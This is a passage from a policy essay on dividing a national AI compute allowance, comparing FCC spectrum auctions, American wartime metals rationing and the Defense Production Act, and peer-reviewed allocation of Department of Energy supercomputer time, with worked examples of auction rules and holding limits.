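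The other small-firm figures look better. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* cites the FCC's count that 484 of 608 winners belonged to the favoured groups. But that count includes firms such as NextWave and Pocket, and the FCC stopped offering instalment credit for new auctions in 1997.

A compute office could avoid the NextWave problem by never extending credit. If developers paid for each quarter in advance, a firm that ran out of money would not yet have a right to the next quarter that it could defend in court.

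### Limits on one carrier's holdings

An auction can let the richest company buy everything, so in 1994 the FCC also capped each carrier's holdings at 45 megahertz in any area. Roughly 180 megahertz were then available for mobile phones, which left room for at least four competitors. As Bazelon and colleagues note, the cap sometimes kept out an incumbent that would have paid the most. The FCC accepted this to increase competition.

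The limit was easy to apply because everyone knew the number in advance. Carriers complained that it stopped them from serving more customers in busy cities. The FCC raised it to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999, and in November 2001 voted to abolish it from January 2003, arguing that competition was now strong and that it could examine mergers one at a time.

Six national carriers operated when the limit on each carrier's spectrum ended, and three do now. The repeal was not the only cause, since large networks cost less to run per customer. But a fixed limit would have forced merging carriers to sell frequencies to someone else, while case-by-case review left officials to judge each deal, usually with a large company promising benefits. Officials did block AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011. The FCC partly returned to limits in 2016, when it reserved some frequencies in a large auction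 for carriers that held few of the most useful ones.

### Frequencies that federal agencies hold

Federal agencies do not bid for spectrum. The government assigns frequencies for federal use and public safety and auctions only part of the rest (Congressional Research Service, 2004). A Commerce Department office manages the federal share, with advice from a committee of the agencies that use it most.

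Kummel reports that in 1995 federal agencies had exclusive use of 14 per cent of the frequencies below 3 gigahertz, the most useful range. Other users had exclusive use of 30 per cent, and the two groups shared the remaining 56 per cent. A congressional committee found that agencies underused many of their frequencies and left some idle. Congress made them give up over 200 megahertz, at an estimated cost to them of $500–600 million and perhaps $1.3 billion, and at first offered no compensation. An agency that could lose spectrum on those terms has good reason to insist that it needs everything it holds.

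A defence ministry with a free share of compute would also never see what that share could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example, the scarcity rent on a reserve of 15,000 H100-equivalents would be $3 an hour per chip, or about $394 million a year. Britain has charged its Ministry of Defence for radio frequencies for years. A compute office could likewise charge the ministry for its share and raise the ministry's budget by the same amount. The ministry could then keep the whole share, or release part of it and spend the money on something else.

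### Auctions in 2026

Congress let the FCC's power to auction spectrum lapse in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025. The first sale since then offered 200 licences and ran from 2 to 23 June 2026, with bids totalling just over $3.5 billion after 72 rounds. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that New York alone sold for more than $974 million, and that Congress had specially authorised this sale while the general power was still expired. Up to $3.3 billion will repay a loan that helps small carriers replace equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

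The licences had a history much like the C block's. The satellite company Dish bought them in an auction that ended in 2015, using small-business discounts that it received through subsidiaries. *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC decided Dish did not qualify for the discounts, and that Dish handed back the licences and paid $500 million. The licences then went unused for more than a decade, according to *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction* (Winslow, 2026).

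Dish's parent, EchoStar, still had to pay the difference if the new sale brought in less than $2.9 billion. Forrester (2026), in *FCC's AWS-3 auction wraps at $3.5bn*, lists it among the 17 qualified bidders, along with SpaceX and the large carriers. An analyst at BNP Paribas noticed that one bidder dropped about 100 licences as soon as the total passed $3 billion. He suspected EchoStar of bidding to push up the price and avoid the payment. The FCC had not yet named the winners, so this was a guess, but EchoStar had a clear motive to bid on licences it did not want. A wealthy AI lab could have a similar motive if higher prices would drain a rival's cash.

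The next, larger sale is due to start on 27 April 2027 and is expected to raise $30–60 billion for 160 megahertz, according to Neenan's *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (2026). The current users will be paid to leave. Satellite companies estimate their moving costs at $4.33 billion and could get up to $6.3 billion more for leaving quickly, and airlines could receive $5.7 billion to replace equipment, for a total of about $16 billion. The FCC declined to hold a round in which Native American tribes could apply for free licences covering their lands. It must auction 800 megahertz in total by September 2034, including 500 that the government now uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* (2026).

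### Bidding to keep a rival out

Kwerel and Strack reject the worry that auctions favour wealthy firms. They argue that licences go to the firms that value them most, and that a small firm with the best business plan can borrow what it needs. This argument is convincing when a firm values a licence for the customers it would serve, but it fails when the firm values the licence for what it would stop a competitor from doing.

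Suppose a compute office has one more block to sell. Lab A, the leader, would gain $10 million by using it. Lab B would gain $18 million, because the block would let it train a frontier model. If B trains that model, A will have to cut its prices and will lose $15 million in profit. Winning is therefore worth $10 million + $15 million = $25 million to A. B stops bidding at $18 million and A wins.

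A pays $8 million more than the block is worth to it in use, and the block produces $10 million of value instead of the $18 million it would have produced for B. The bid is still profitable for A. Suppose A earns $40 million without the block when it is alone at the frontier, and so $50 million with it. If B wins, A earns $25 million and B earns $18 million, a total of $43 million. The two labs together earn more when B stays out, because customers then pay more, so A can always afford to outbid B. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the same motive in 1982 for monopolists who buy up patents. Better access to loans would not help B, because banks would lend to A just as readily.

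A's strategy gets expensive if more compute is on sale. If two blocks were available and B needed only one, A would have to buy both at $18 million each. It would pay $36 million for $20 million of use and $15 million of protected profit, and lose $1 million. But if B needed three of four blocks to train its model, A could shut it out by buying just two. The second case is more likely, particularly under a tight allowance, because frontier training takes very large amounts of compute at once.

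### Limits, reserves and discounts

The table shows how different rules would change the sale of the single block. It adds two bidders, a cloud company that values the block at $9 million and a start-up that values it at $6 million, and leaves out the small raises between bids.

| Rule | Winner | Price paid ($ million) | Value of the block in use ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction, if A ignored the effect on B | B | 10 | 18 |
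| Open auction, with A bidding to exclude B | A | 18 | 10 |
| Holding limit that stops A from bidding | B | 9 | 18 |
| Block reserved for small firms, with B too large | Start-up | Minimum price | 6 |
| 25 per cent discount for B | A | 24 | 10 |
| 30 per cent discount for B | B | 17.5 | 18 |

A holding limit works best here, though it halves the treasury's revenue. The limit is hard to set. With an allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 40 per cent limit would let a developer finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months, against four months with the whole allowance. A 10 per cent limit would stretch the run to more than three years, so no one could compete at the frontier. The limit would also have to count compute that a developer rents or controls through partners. Otherwise a developer could buy through a cloud company, as Dish bought through subsidiaries.

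Reserving blocks for small firms excludes A but can also exclude B, a serious frontier competitor that might be too large to qualify under any reasonable definition of "small". A start-up that does qualify may have little use for the block, or may be funded by A.

The right discount depends on A's and B's private values, which the office would have to guess. With 25 per cent off, the C block rate, B can bid up to $24 million, because it would pay only $18 million of that. A still wins but pays more. Any discount over 28 per cent lets B win. If the office set the discount too high, it would give B money it did not need.

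Whether B should win is a separate question. A government worried about a race between developers might prefer one frontier lab to two, since it would have fewer firms to supervise. An open auction would leave only one, but the winner would be the lab with the most to gain from having no competitor, whatever its safety record.

### Leases of fixed length

FCC licences issued in the 1990s usually ran for ten years. The 1993 law allowed auctions only for new licences, so holders have generally renewed theirs without bidding again. Bazelon and colleagues discuss limiting licence terms and then holding a new auction, as insurance against unforeseen problems, but warn that this might weaken the incentive to invest.

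Short leases alone would not stop A from keeping B out. Suppose the office leases the same block for a year at a time over five years, and each lab's values are spread evenly across those years. A would bid up to $5 million each year, of which $2 million is for use and $3 million for keeping B out, and B would bid up to $3.6 million. A would win every year, but it would have to keep winning, whereas it would have to win a permanent share only once. If B won one lease and trained a model good enough to keep its customers, A could no longer gain by keeping B out and would bid only $2 million. One unusually good year for B, or one new investor, could end A's lead.

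Leases also let the total shrink. If a new agreement halved the national allowance, the office could sell fewer leases next time without taking any back. Each lease would have to last at least as long as a full training run, which could take most of a year. It would probably have to last longer if developers were to build data centres in reliance on it. The office could sell two-year leases with half of them expiring each year, provided that the half on sale was enough for a newcomer to train with.

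### Who can pay, and what the revenue could fund

Verizon spent $45.5 billion in the 2020 C-band sale, more than half of the total bid. Very few companies can spend that much, and analysts expected the three big carriers to take most of the licences in the 2026 sale too. Bidding for compute among frontier AI developers could be even more lopsided. Some developers belong to companies with huge profits from search, advertising or cloud services, while others depend on investors who may lose patience before a model earns anything. Universities and hospitals could not compete with either group.

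Auction revenue could also help universities rent compute. In the running example, an auction would raise about $2.6 billion a year. Giving universities enough to rent 5,000 H100-equivalents at the market price of $5 an hour would cost $219 million a year, or 8 per cent of that revenue. Universities could spend the grants when they needed the chips, and unlike a reserve, this would leave no compute idle between projects. The auction revenue could also pay for inspectors and chip meters.

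Developers that had to buy their shares of the allowance would probably not charge customers more as a result. Kwerel and Strack observed that mobile carriers that bought their licences charged no more than those that received them free, which fits the evidence on carbon permits.

The harder political problem is that the chips already exist. Apart from resales such as those of the NextWave licences, the FCC mostly sold newly cleared frequencies and left current holders alone or paid them to move. A compute auction would make companies bid for the right to run machines they already owned, and losing bidders would have idle data centres. A government could start by allocating most of the allowance according to past use and auctioning a tenth of it, then raise the auctioned share each year as old chips wore out. It could use the early revenue to buy out owners who wanted to leave.

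The treasury should not set the rules, because it can earn more from a worse allocation. In the example, it earns $24 million when a badly chosen discount lets A pay a high price to keep B out, but only $9 million when a holding limit gives the block to the lab that would use it best. A similar concern led Congress in 1993 to bar the FCC from considering revenue when it decided which services should get which frequencies. A compute law could bar officials from considering revenue when they set holding limits.

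## Steel, copper and aluminium in the American war economy

American federal agencies keep their radio frequencies out of the auctions, so the army does not have to compete with mobile networks for them. During the Second World War, however, officials in Washington had to weigh military needs against civilian ones every three months when they allocated steel, copper and aluminium. They had tried two other methods first, and a compute office could easily make the same mistakes.

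### Priority ratings

From the summer of 1940, the government rated its urgent orders. Ratings used the letters A, B and C, with ten grades under each, and a supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. A rating set an order's place in the queue but did not limit how much metal the buyer could ask for.

Officials gave the A-1 rating very freely because nobody could blame them for a late delivery if they had rated the order A-1. Contractors could also apply their own rating to any material they thought they needed for the job. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) calls this "priorities inflation".

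Suppose a mill can roll 1,000 tons of steel in a month and holds A-1 orders for 2,500. The rating no longer helps the mill choose, so it fills the orders by date. Steel for a ship the navy will launch next year may then go out before steel for an escort vessel it needs now.

After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave the military almost unlimited money. In the first half of 1942, the military and other war agencies signed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the wartime agencies, describes a high priority rating by then as a "hunting license", because the holder could look for steel but might not find any. In June 1942, manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings in a week. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

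### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt had created in January 1942, replaced part of this system that summer. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its orders, their ratings, its stocks and its needs for the months ahead. The Board added up the reports and told each plant how much of each metal it could buy in the next quarter. If the Board cut a plant's copper, it could also withhold the steel that the plant would have used with it.

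The official history gives the plan's coverage as 30,000 plants in one chapter and 10,000 large contractors in another. Either number was more than the Board's staff could handle. Makers of parts often did not know which weapons their parts would go into, and critics pointed out that a lost form could force a factory to close. The Army also disliked the plan because it would end the Army's control over ratings. The reports uncovered large hoards of metal, but Time wrote that red tape had strangled the plan.

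Neither method dealt with the main problem, which was that the agencies had ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 their programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, while estimated capacity was $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, records that the Army's programme fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered.

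### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had led the joint Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed the third method. The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, started it in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that anyone who controlled those three could steer the rest of the economy. Each quarter it worked like this:

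1. Every "claimant agency", a government body that spoke for a group of users, told the Board how much metal its programmes needed. It based the figure on lists from its contractors of the metal in each product.
2. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and set each agency's share, called an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each contractor's share carried a number that identified the programme and the month.
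4. The contractors passed parts of their shares, with the number, to their subcontractors.
5. The number reached the mill with the order for metal. The mill shipped the metal and reported the shipment to the Board.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) names seven claimants: the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, a unit for aircraft, the Lend-Lease office that supplied the Allies, the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The claimants sat on the Requirements Committee, but its chairman alone made the decisions. Makers of common goods such as bolts and electric motors, which went into hundreds of products, got their metal directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated under the plan risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

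This was a ration, because the numbers in circulation added up to roughly the metal available. It was also less centralised than the plan it replaced, since the Board made a few large decisions and left the detail to the agencies and contractors.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943.

| Metal | Agencies asked for | Supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
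|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than was available, partly because they expected the Board to cut their requests. The Board then allotted about 9 per cent more than the supply. Its report *War Production in 1944* explains that this was deliberate, because some allotments always went unused when a programme changed or a factory lacked workers.

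One claimant, the office that allotted aluminium to aircraft makers, evaded the Plan for a while. It overstated its needs and did not cut its production schedule when it received less than it had asked for. The Board needed about two quarters to bring the office's stated needs into line with its production.

### Did it raise production?

In constant 1943 prices, American munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the jump in 1943.

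Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, mainly because orders fell. They also tested whether output grew faster after the Plan began, allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. The estimated effect was positive for everything except aircraft, but never statistically significant. They credit the boom mostly to generous contracts, which drew in firms and workers.

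The Controlled Materials Plan probably didn't cause the wartime boom. This matters less to a compute office than to a historian of the war, because the office couldn't raise the total anyway. But it also implies that the Plan never faced a long and severe shortage, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. Contractors let allotments lapse, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce. The government had met the shortage by paying for new plants, which also let newcomers enter. Richard Reynolds, for instance, used his political connections to get a government loan and started refining aluminium. Under a national compute allowance, a newcomer couldn't enter by building more capacity, because the cap would cover the new chips as well.

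### Who went short

In 1944 the military agencies received about 55 per cent of the carbon steel, 75 per cent of the alloy steel and 78 per cent of the aluminium. With exports, mostly to the Allies, the shares were 65, 81 and 92 per cent. The Office of Civilian Requirements, which handled claims for household goods, got less than 1.5 per cent of the carbon steel, or about 870,000 tons. Other agencies made claims for other civilian users, such as railways, farms and oil companies. But according to the official history, the military sometimes took too much from equally good claims, including those of railways, workers' housing and farm machinery.

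Firms that worked only for the civilian market suffered first. *The Problem of "Priority" Unemployment* describes how aluminium die casters and nickel platers without priority ratings ran short of metal before the country was fully at war. Large corporations got most of the contracts, so many small manufacturers had idle machines. Households went without new appliances. According to *Time*, the Board planned in mid-1945 for 265,000 refrigerators in a quarter, compared with the average of 888,000 a quarter that Americans bought in 1941.

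Total consumption nevertheless rose each year from 1942, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Some economists distrust such figures because price controls and shortages make wartime prices hard to compare with peacetime ones. But the economy grew fast enough to supply a huge war and leave households with about as much as before. A country under a compute cap would also lack this advantage.

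### How the controls ended

In September 1944, when the war seemed to be going well, the military returned more than 300,000 tons of steel that the Board had allotted to it for the following quarter, and the Board set up a reserve for civilian goods. Then fighting in Europe used up more ammunition than planners had expected. On 7 December the Board froze most civilian production at the level it had authorised for that quarter.

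In a letter of 9 August 1945, President Truman asked the War Production Board to keep some controls and lift them as soon as nobody needed them (Truman Library, 1945). Later that month the Board dropped all but 40 of its 400 controls on industry, and it ended the Controlled Materials Plan on 30 September. Truman then closed the Board and gave its remaining powers to a new agency, which he ordered to move industry to peacetime production "free from wartime Government controls" (Truman Library, *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*).

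### The Defense Production Act

Truman regained some of those powers in September 1950, during the Korean War, when he signed the Defense Production Act. His administration revived the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951. The Eisenhower administration ended the plan in 1953, and Congress let the Act's powers over wages and prices lapse that year. The parts that remain let the president put defence orders ahead of others, allocate scarce goods, and use loans and other incentives to expand production.

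Today's priority system has only two ratings. A supplier must fill a DX order before a DO order, and a DO order before an unrated one. The Defense Department routinely puts DO on its contracts, but only programmes approved by the defence secretary or the deputy secretary may use DX. Keeping DX scarce prevents the overuse of top ratings seen in 1941. But a DO rating still sets only an order's place in the queue and doesn't limit its quantity. If the Pentagon placed DO orders for more chips than Nvidia could make, Nvidia would fill the ones due soonest and civilian customers would wait.

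The allocation power covers "materials, services, and facilities", which would plausibly include AI chips, cloud computing and data centres. The regulations provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for defence orders that have not yet arrived, a directive requires it to do or stop doing something, and an allotment limits the quantity it may devote to a given use. A president could, for example, order every large data centre to reserve 15 per cent of its chip-hours for defence, or limit the hours that each developer may spend on training. Such orders would come close to dividing a national compute allowance without a new law.

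The Act lets the president control the general distribution of a good in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship to civilians. A developer would certainly ask a court whether a shortage created by a treaty meets that test, and whether keeping to a treaty counts as national defence. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War, so there is little case law to settle either question.

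### Threats against AI companies

The Defense Production Act has come up in several disputes over AI. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its models to unrestricted military use or lose its contract. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said in the article that no government had ever used the Act to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. A government-contracts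 lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* expected a wave of lawsuits.

Lawyers disagree more about how far an order under the Act could go than about whether the Act covers AI companies. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* notes that the Act has traditionally been used for production and supply. A company that must put a federal contract first still gets paid. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that a model's safeguards are part of how it was trained, so an order to remove them would be an order for a different product. The commentary also takes seriously the Pentagon's position that Congress, the courts and the chain of command, rather than software suppliers, normally decide what the military may do. An order for chip-hours would avoid most of this argument, because the company already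 sells them.

The government never carried out the threat. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its tools. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to bar the company from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the board to take him back, the Washington Post reported. One official said they could have made Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense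 Production Act*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. By then the press had reported threats and discussions, but no order under the Act that rationed AI models, chips or data centres.

### A defence share of compute

The wartime experience supports giving the defence ministry a fixed quantity of chip-hours rather than giving its jobs a high priority. A priority would give every contractor a reason to describe its training run as vital to defence, while a fixed quantity would force the ministry to choose among its own projects.

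A neutral office should set that quantity, and it should expect inflated requests. The Board's reviewers found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months. Idle chips would be easier to find, because data centres record chip use. Quarterly reviews would also suit compute. The Board gave agencies firm allotments for the current quarter and, if a programme might shrink, smaller advance allotments for later quarters, sometimes half as large. A developer could plan a long training run around such allotments, and the office could still change the later ones.

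However, the office could not copy the Board's practice of allotting more than the supply. At the carbon-steel rate, it would allot 108,600 H100-equivalents from an allowance of 100,000. If everyone used their full share, the country would break its agreement.

Small users would need a simpler procedure. In late 1943 the smallest 85 per cent of steel applications accounted for only 10 per cent of the metal, and the Board later cut applications from 210,000 a year to 120,000. A compute office could put a tenth of the allowance on the open market for small users and examine only the large claims, provided that it could use its chip register to detect a big developer posing as many small ones.

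The chain of agencies is the part of the Plan that would most change competition among developers. A metalworking firm got its steel through whichever agency had ordered its products. If compute were allocated the same way, a developer's share would depend on the agency sponsoring it, and a developer in Anthropic's position could lose its chips along with its contracts. That would give the state strong control over frontier AI development. To keep more than one independent lab, a government would need a civilian claimant with a large share of its own. The Office of Civilian Requirements is a poor precedent because it had 1.5 per cent of the steel.

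### Would the controls end?

The Defense Production Act is the main evidence that emergency powers outlive emergencies. Presidents have used it for baby formula, hurricane relief and California's electricity supply. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In July he used it to let the Commerce Department restrict exports of recoverable minerals, according to *Trump Invokes Defence Act for Critical Minerals Control* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the law has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

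The rationing itself ended on time, though. The Controlled Materials Plan closed within weeks of Japan's surrender, and its revival ended when the fighting in Korea did. Officials could tell when a war was over, and manufacturers were impatient to sell cars and refrigerators again. A compute cap might have no such clear end point. Developers with free shares of the allowance might also lobby to keep the controls, as holders of oil import tickets did. A compute law could expire every few years unless the legislature renewed it, as most of the Defense Production Act does, though Congress has repeatedly renewed that act.

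## Supercomputer time awarded to scientists by peer review

Scientists compete for time on the American government's largest open computers, and panels of other scientists judge which projects deserve it. The War Production Board divided metal among agencies, which chose their own contractors. The supercomputer programmes allocate compute itself, so they are the closest existing model for a science share of a national allowance.

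### Three programmes on the same machines

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs two very large supercomputers for open research, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It keeps another, El Capitan in California, for the nuclear weapons programme, so weapons designers don't compete with other scientists for time.

The department measures time in node-hours. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a project that runs on 1,000 nodes for ten hours uses 10,000 node-hours. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with four AI chips.

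*2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) describes a split of 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three programmes. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), followed by the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). ASCR is the DOE office for advanced scientific computing research.

| Programme | Share of time | Purpose | Who chooses |
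|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Very large projects in any field | Managers of the two computing centres, after peer review |
| ALCC | 10–30% | Projects that serve DOE's mission or respond to national emergencies | DOE programme managers, after peer review |
| Directors' reserve | Up to 10% | Preparatory tests and the centres' own priorities | The directors of the two centres |

The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates the share of the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) at 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for the year starting in July 2026.

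The department has changed these shares before. INCITE began in 2004 with 10 per cent of the time on the department's scientific computers, and the DOE Office of Science then planned to raise this to at least 80 per cent on the new machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Its third centre, NERSC in California, works more like the wartime metals plan. According to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, 80 per cent of the time there goes to "mission science", and DOE programme managers award most of it to teams the department already funds.

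### One proposal from call to award

Gaute Hagen, a nuclear physicist at Oak Ridge, applied in the 2026 round for supercomputer time to calculate the structure and reactions of atomic nuclei from basic principles. Applications closed on 16 June 2025.

An INCITE applicant writes up to 15 pages on the scientific problem, the method and the planned runs, and must show that no smaller computer could do the work and that the code runs efficiently on many nodes at once. Teams that haven't measured their code's efficiency can ask a centre's director for a small amount of time from the reserve to do so.

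INCITE (2024) requires at least one specialist from each computing centre to check every proposal for technical readiness, mostly by studying the speed measurements. A good project whose code is not ready may get a little time from the reserve to improve it. Meanwhile, a panel of scientists in the applicant's field rates and ranks the science, with one lead reviewer and two others for each proposal. Panel members do not take part in discussions where they have a conflict of interest.

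An awards committee of centre directors and senior managers then works from the panels' rankings. It uses the technical review to remove projects that aren't ready, and often grants less time than applicants asked for so that more projects can run. DOE must approve the awards. An applicant can appeal over a clerical or procedural mistake, but INCITE won't reconsider the scientific judgment.

Hagen's project won 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine (INCITE, 2026). The Frontier award is equivalent to using the whole machine for about four days, or 114 nodes for a year.

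Winners pay nothing if they share their results. Companies can apply on the same terms, and the Oak Ridge computing centre lists 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for the fusion company Type One Energy (OLCF, 2026). A company that wants to keep its results private must pay the full cost, which is a sensible condition for a science reserve because it discourages firms from using free public compute for ordinary commercial work.

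### Unused time

INCITE hands out the whole year's time at once, so the centres have to take time back from slow projects. Argonne reviews usage twice a year, according to ALCF's *Pullback Policy*. Suppose Hagen's team had used only 100,000 of its 1.2 million Aurora node-hours by 1 May. That is under 10 per cent, so the centre could take back up to 30 per cent of the remaining 1.1 million, or 330,000. If it did, and the team had used only 250,000 in total by 1 September, the centre could take up to half of the 620,000 left. Managers discuss each case with the project's leader before taking any time back.

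ALCC has similar cuts for 2026–27, on 1 November and 1 March. A project that has used less than a quarter of its time by March loses half of what remains, according to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. The centres need these rules because many projects start late while others run out early, as NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains.

A project that has used its whole award can keep submitting jobs, which run at lower priority. A compute office could copy this if its national allowance were a stock of chips, since the extra jobs would use hours that would otherwise go unused. Under a yearly FLOP limit, those jobs would use up part of the allowance.

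### The 2026 round

INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 and accepted 75. It accepted 56 of the 122 new proposals (46 per cent) and 19 of the 20 requests to continue an existing project. The table uses Berrill and colleagues' figures for each machine.

| Machine | Requested (million node-hours) | Awarded (million node-hours) | Awarded as a share of requests | Median award (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
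| Frontier | 82 | 37 | 45% | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 | 29.3 | 55% | 780,000 |
| Polaris | 6.9 | 2.45 | 36% | 150,000 |

Demand is growing. Applicants requested about 142 million node-hours for 2026. Two years earlier they requested 103.5 million in 108 proposals, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, though the machines were not all the same. The success rate was still high by INCITE's standards, since historically only a quarter to a third of new proposals won time.

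The reviewers judged 88 per cent of the 2026 proposals, about 125, to be worth supporting. The teams behind about 50 of these received no computer time, and for them the result depended on small differences in rank.

The call for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, and winners will start work on 1 February 2027. Polaris is no longer in the programme, so the 2027 projects will run only on Frontier and Aurora.

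### Lighter rules for smaller requests

A months-long review would make little sense for a graduate student who needs a few hundred chip-hours, so the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most American university research in computer science, varies its review with the size of the request. Its ACCESS programme, which opened in 2022, gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on university supercomputers.

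| ACCESS tier | Maximum credits | What the applicant writes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A short description | Staff check eligibility |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Staff check that the request is reasonable |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Reviewers judge merit |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | Ten pages | A panel decides twice a year |

The lower tiers are close to first come, first served, with a limit on each request. This works because the requests are small and a mistaken award wastes little computing time. The War Production Board cut back on steel applications for a similar reason. A large applicant is less likely to pose as many small ones here, because university researchers have known supervisors.

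The National AI Research Resource is an NSF pilot that opened in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers access to AI chips, data and models. Applicants send short proposals, and staff match the winners with government machines or compute that companies have donated. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version, but ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards* still describes it as a pilot. Under a national allowance, each donated chip-hour would come out of the donor's own share, so companies would probably give less.

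EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, runs a separate scheme for companies that develop AI. A start-up can get up to 5,000 chip-hours almost at once on a first-come basis, or up to 50,000 after a quick check. Experts review larger requests. Even 50,000 chip-hours is small compared with the median INCITE award on Frontier, which is 2.8 million chip-hours, counting four chips per node. In 2024 a European contest gave four start-ups 2 million chip-hours each, and the Latvian company Tilde used its award to train a language model with 30 billion parameters. Two million chip-hours is equivalent to running about 230 chips for a year, far fewer than frontier developers use. South Korea and India have held larger contests among firms for chips that the state bought.

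### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 (Skinner). The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Other agencies joined in 2026 and together committed more than $5 billion, including over $1.3 billion from the Defense Department for the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

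By late 2026 Genesis had not changed the published division of time. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) appeared five months after the order and still offered up to 60 per cent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. ALCC kept its range of 10 to 30 per cent.

"Up to 60 per cent" is a ceiling, so it guarantees open science no minimum share. Genesis projects could also receive more computer time without any change in the percentages, because ALCC selects projects partly by how well they answer national priorities, which now include Genesis, and the directors can use their reserve for strategic work. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* already describes Aurora as a machine for Genesis research. A compute law meant to protect scientists would need to set a minimum share for them.

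New machines might ease the competition, but they were late. HPE is building Lux, the first dedicated Genesis system, with AMD and Oak Ridge, and still called it "upcoming" in July 2026. Argonne's two planned systems, Solstice and Equinox, were also at an early stage. The department announced Solstice in 2025 with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would make it much larger than Frontier. Scientists may not get all of this capacity. A DOE official told Reuters in October 2025 that the companies behind Lux would supply the equipment and capital and share the computing power with the department. A national allowance would need a rule for such machines, because a developer could otherwise get extra compute through the science share by helping to pay for a machine.

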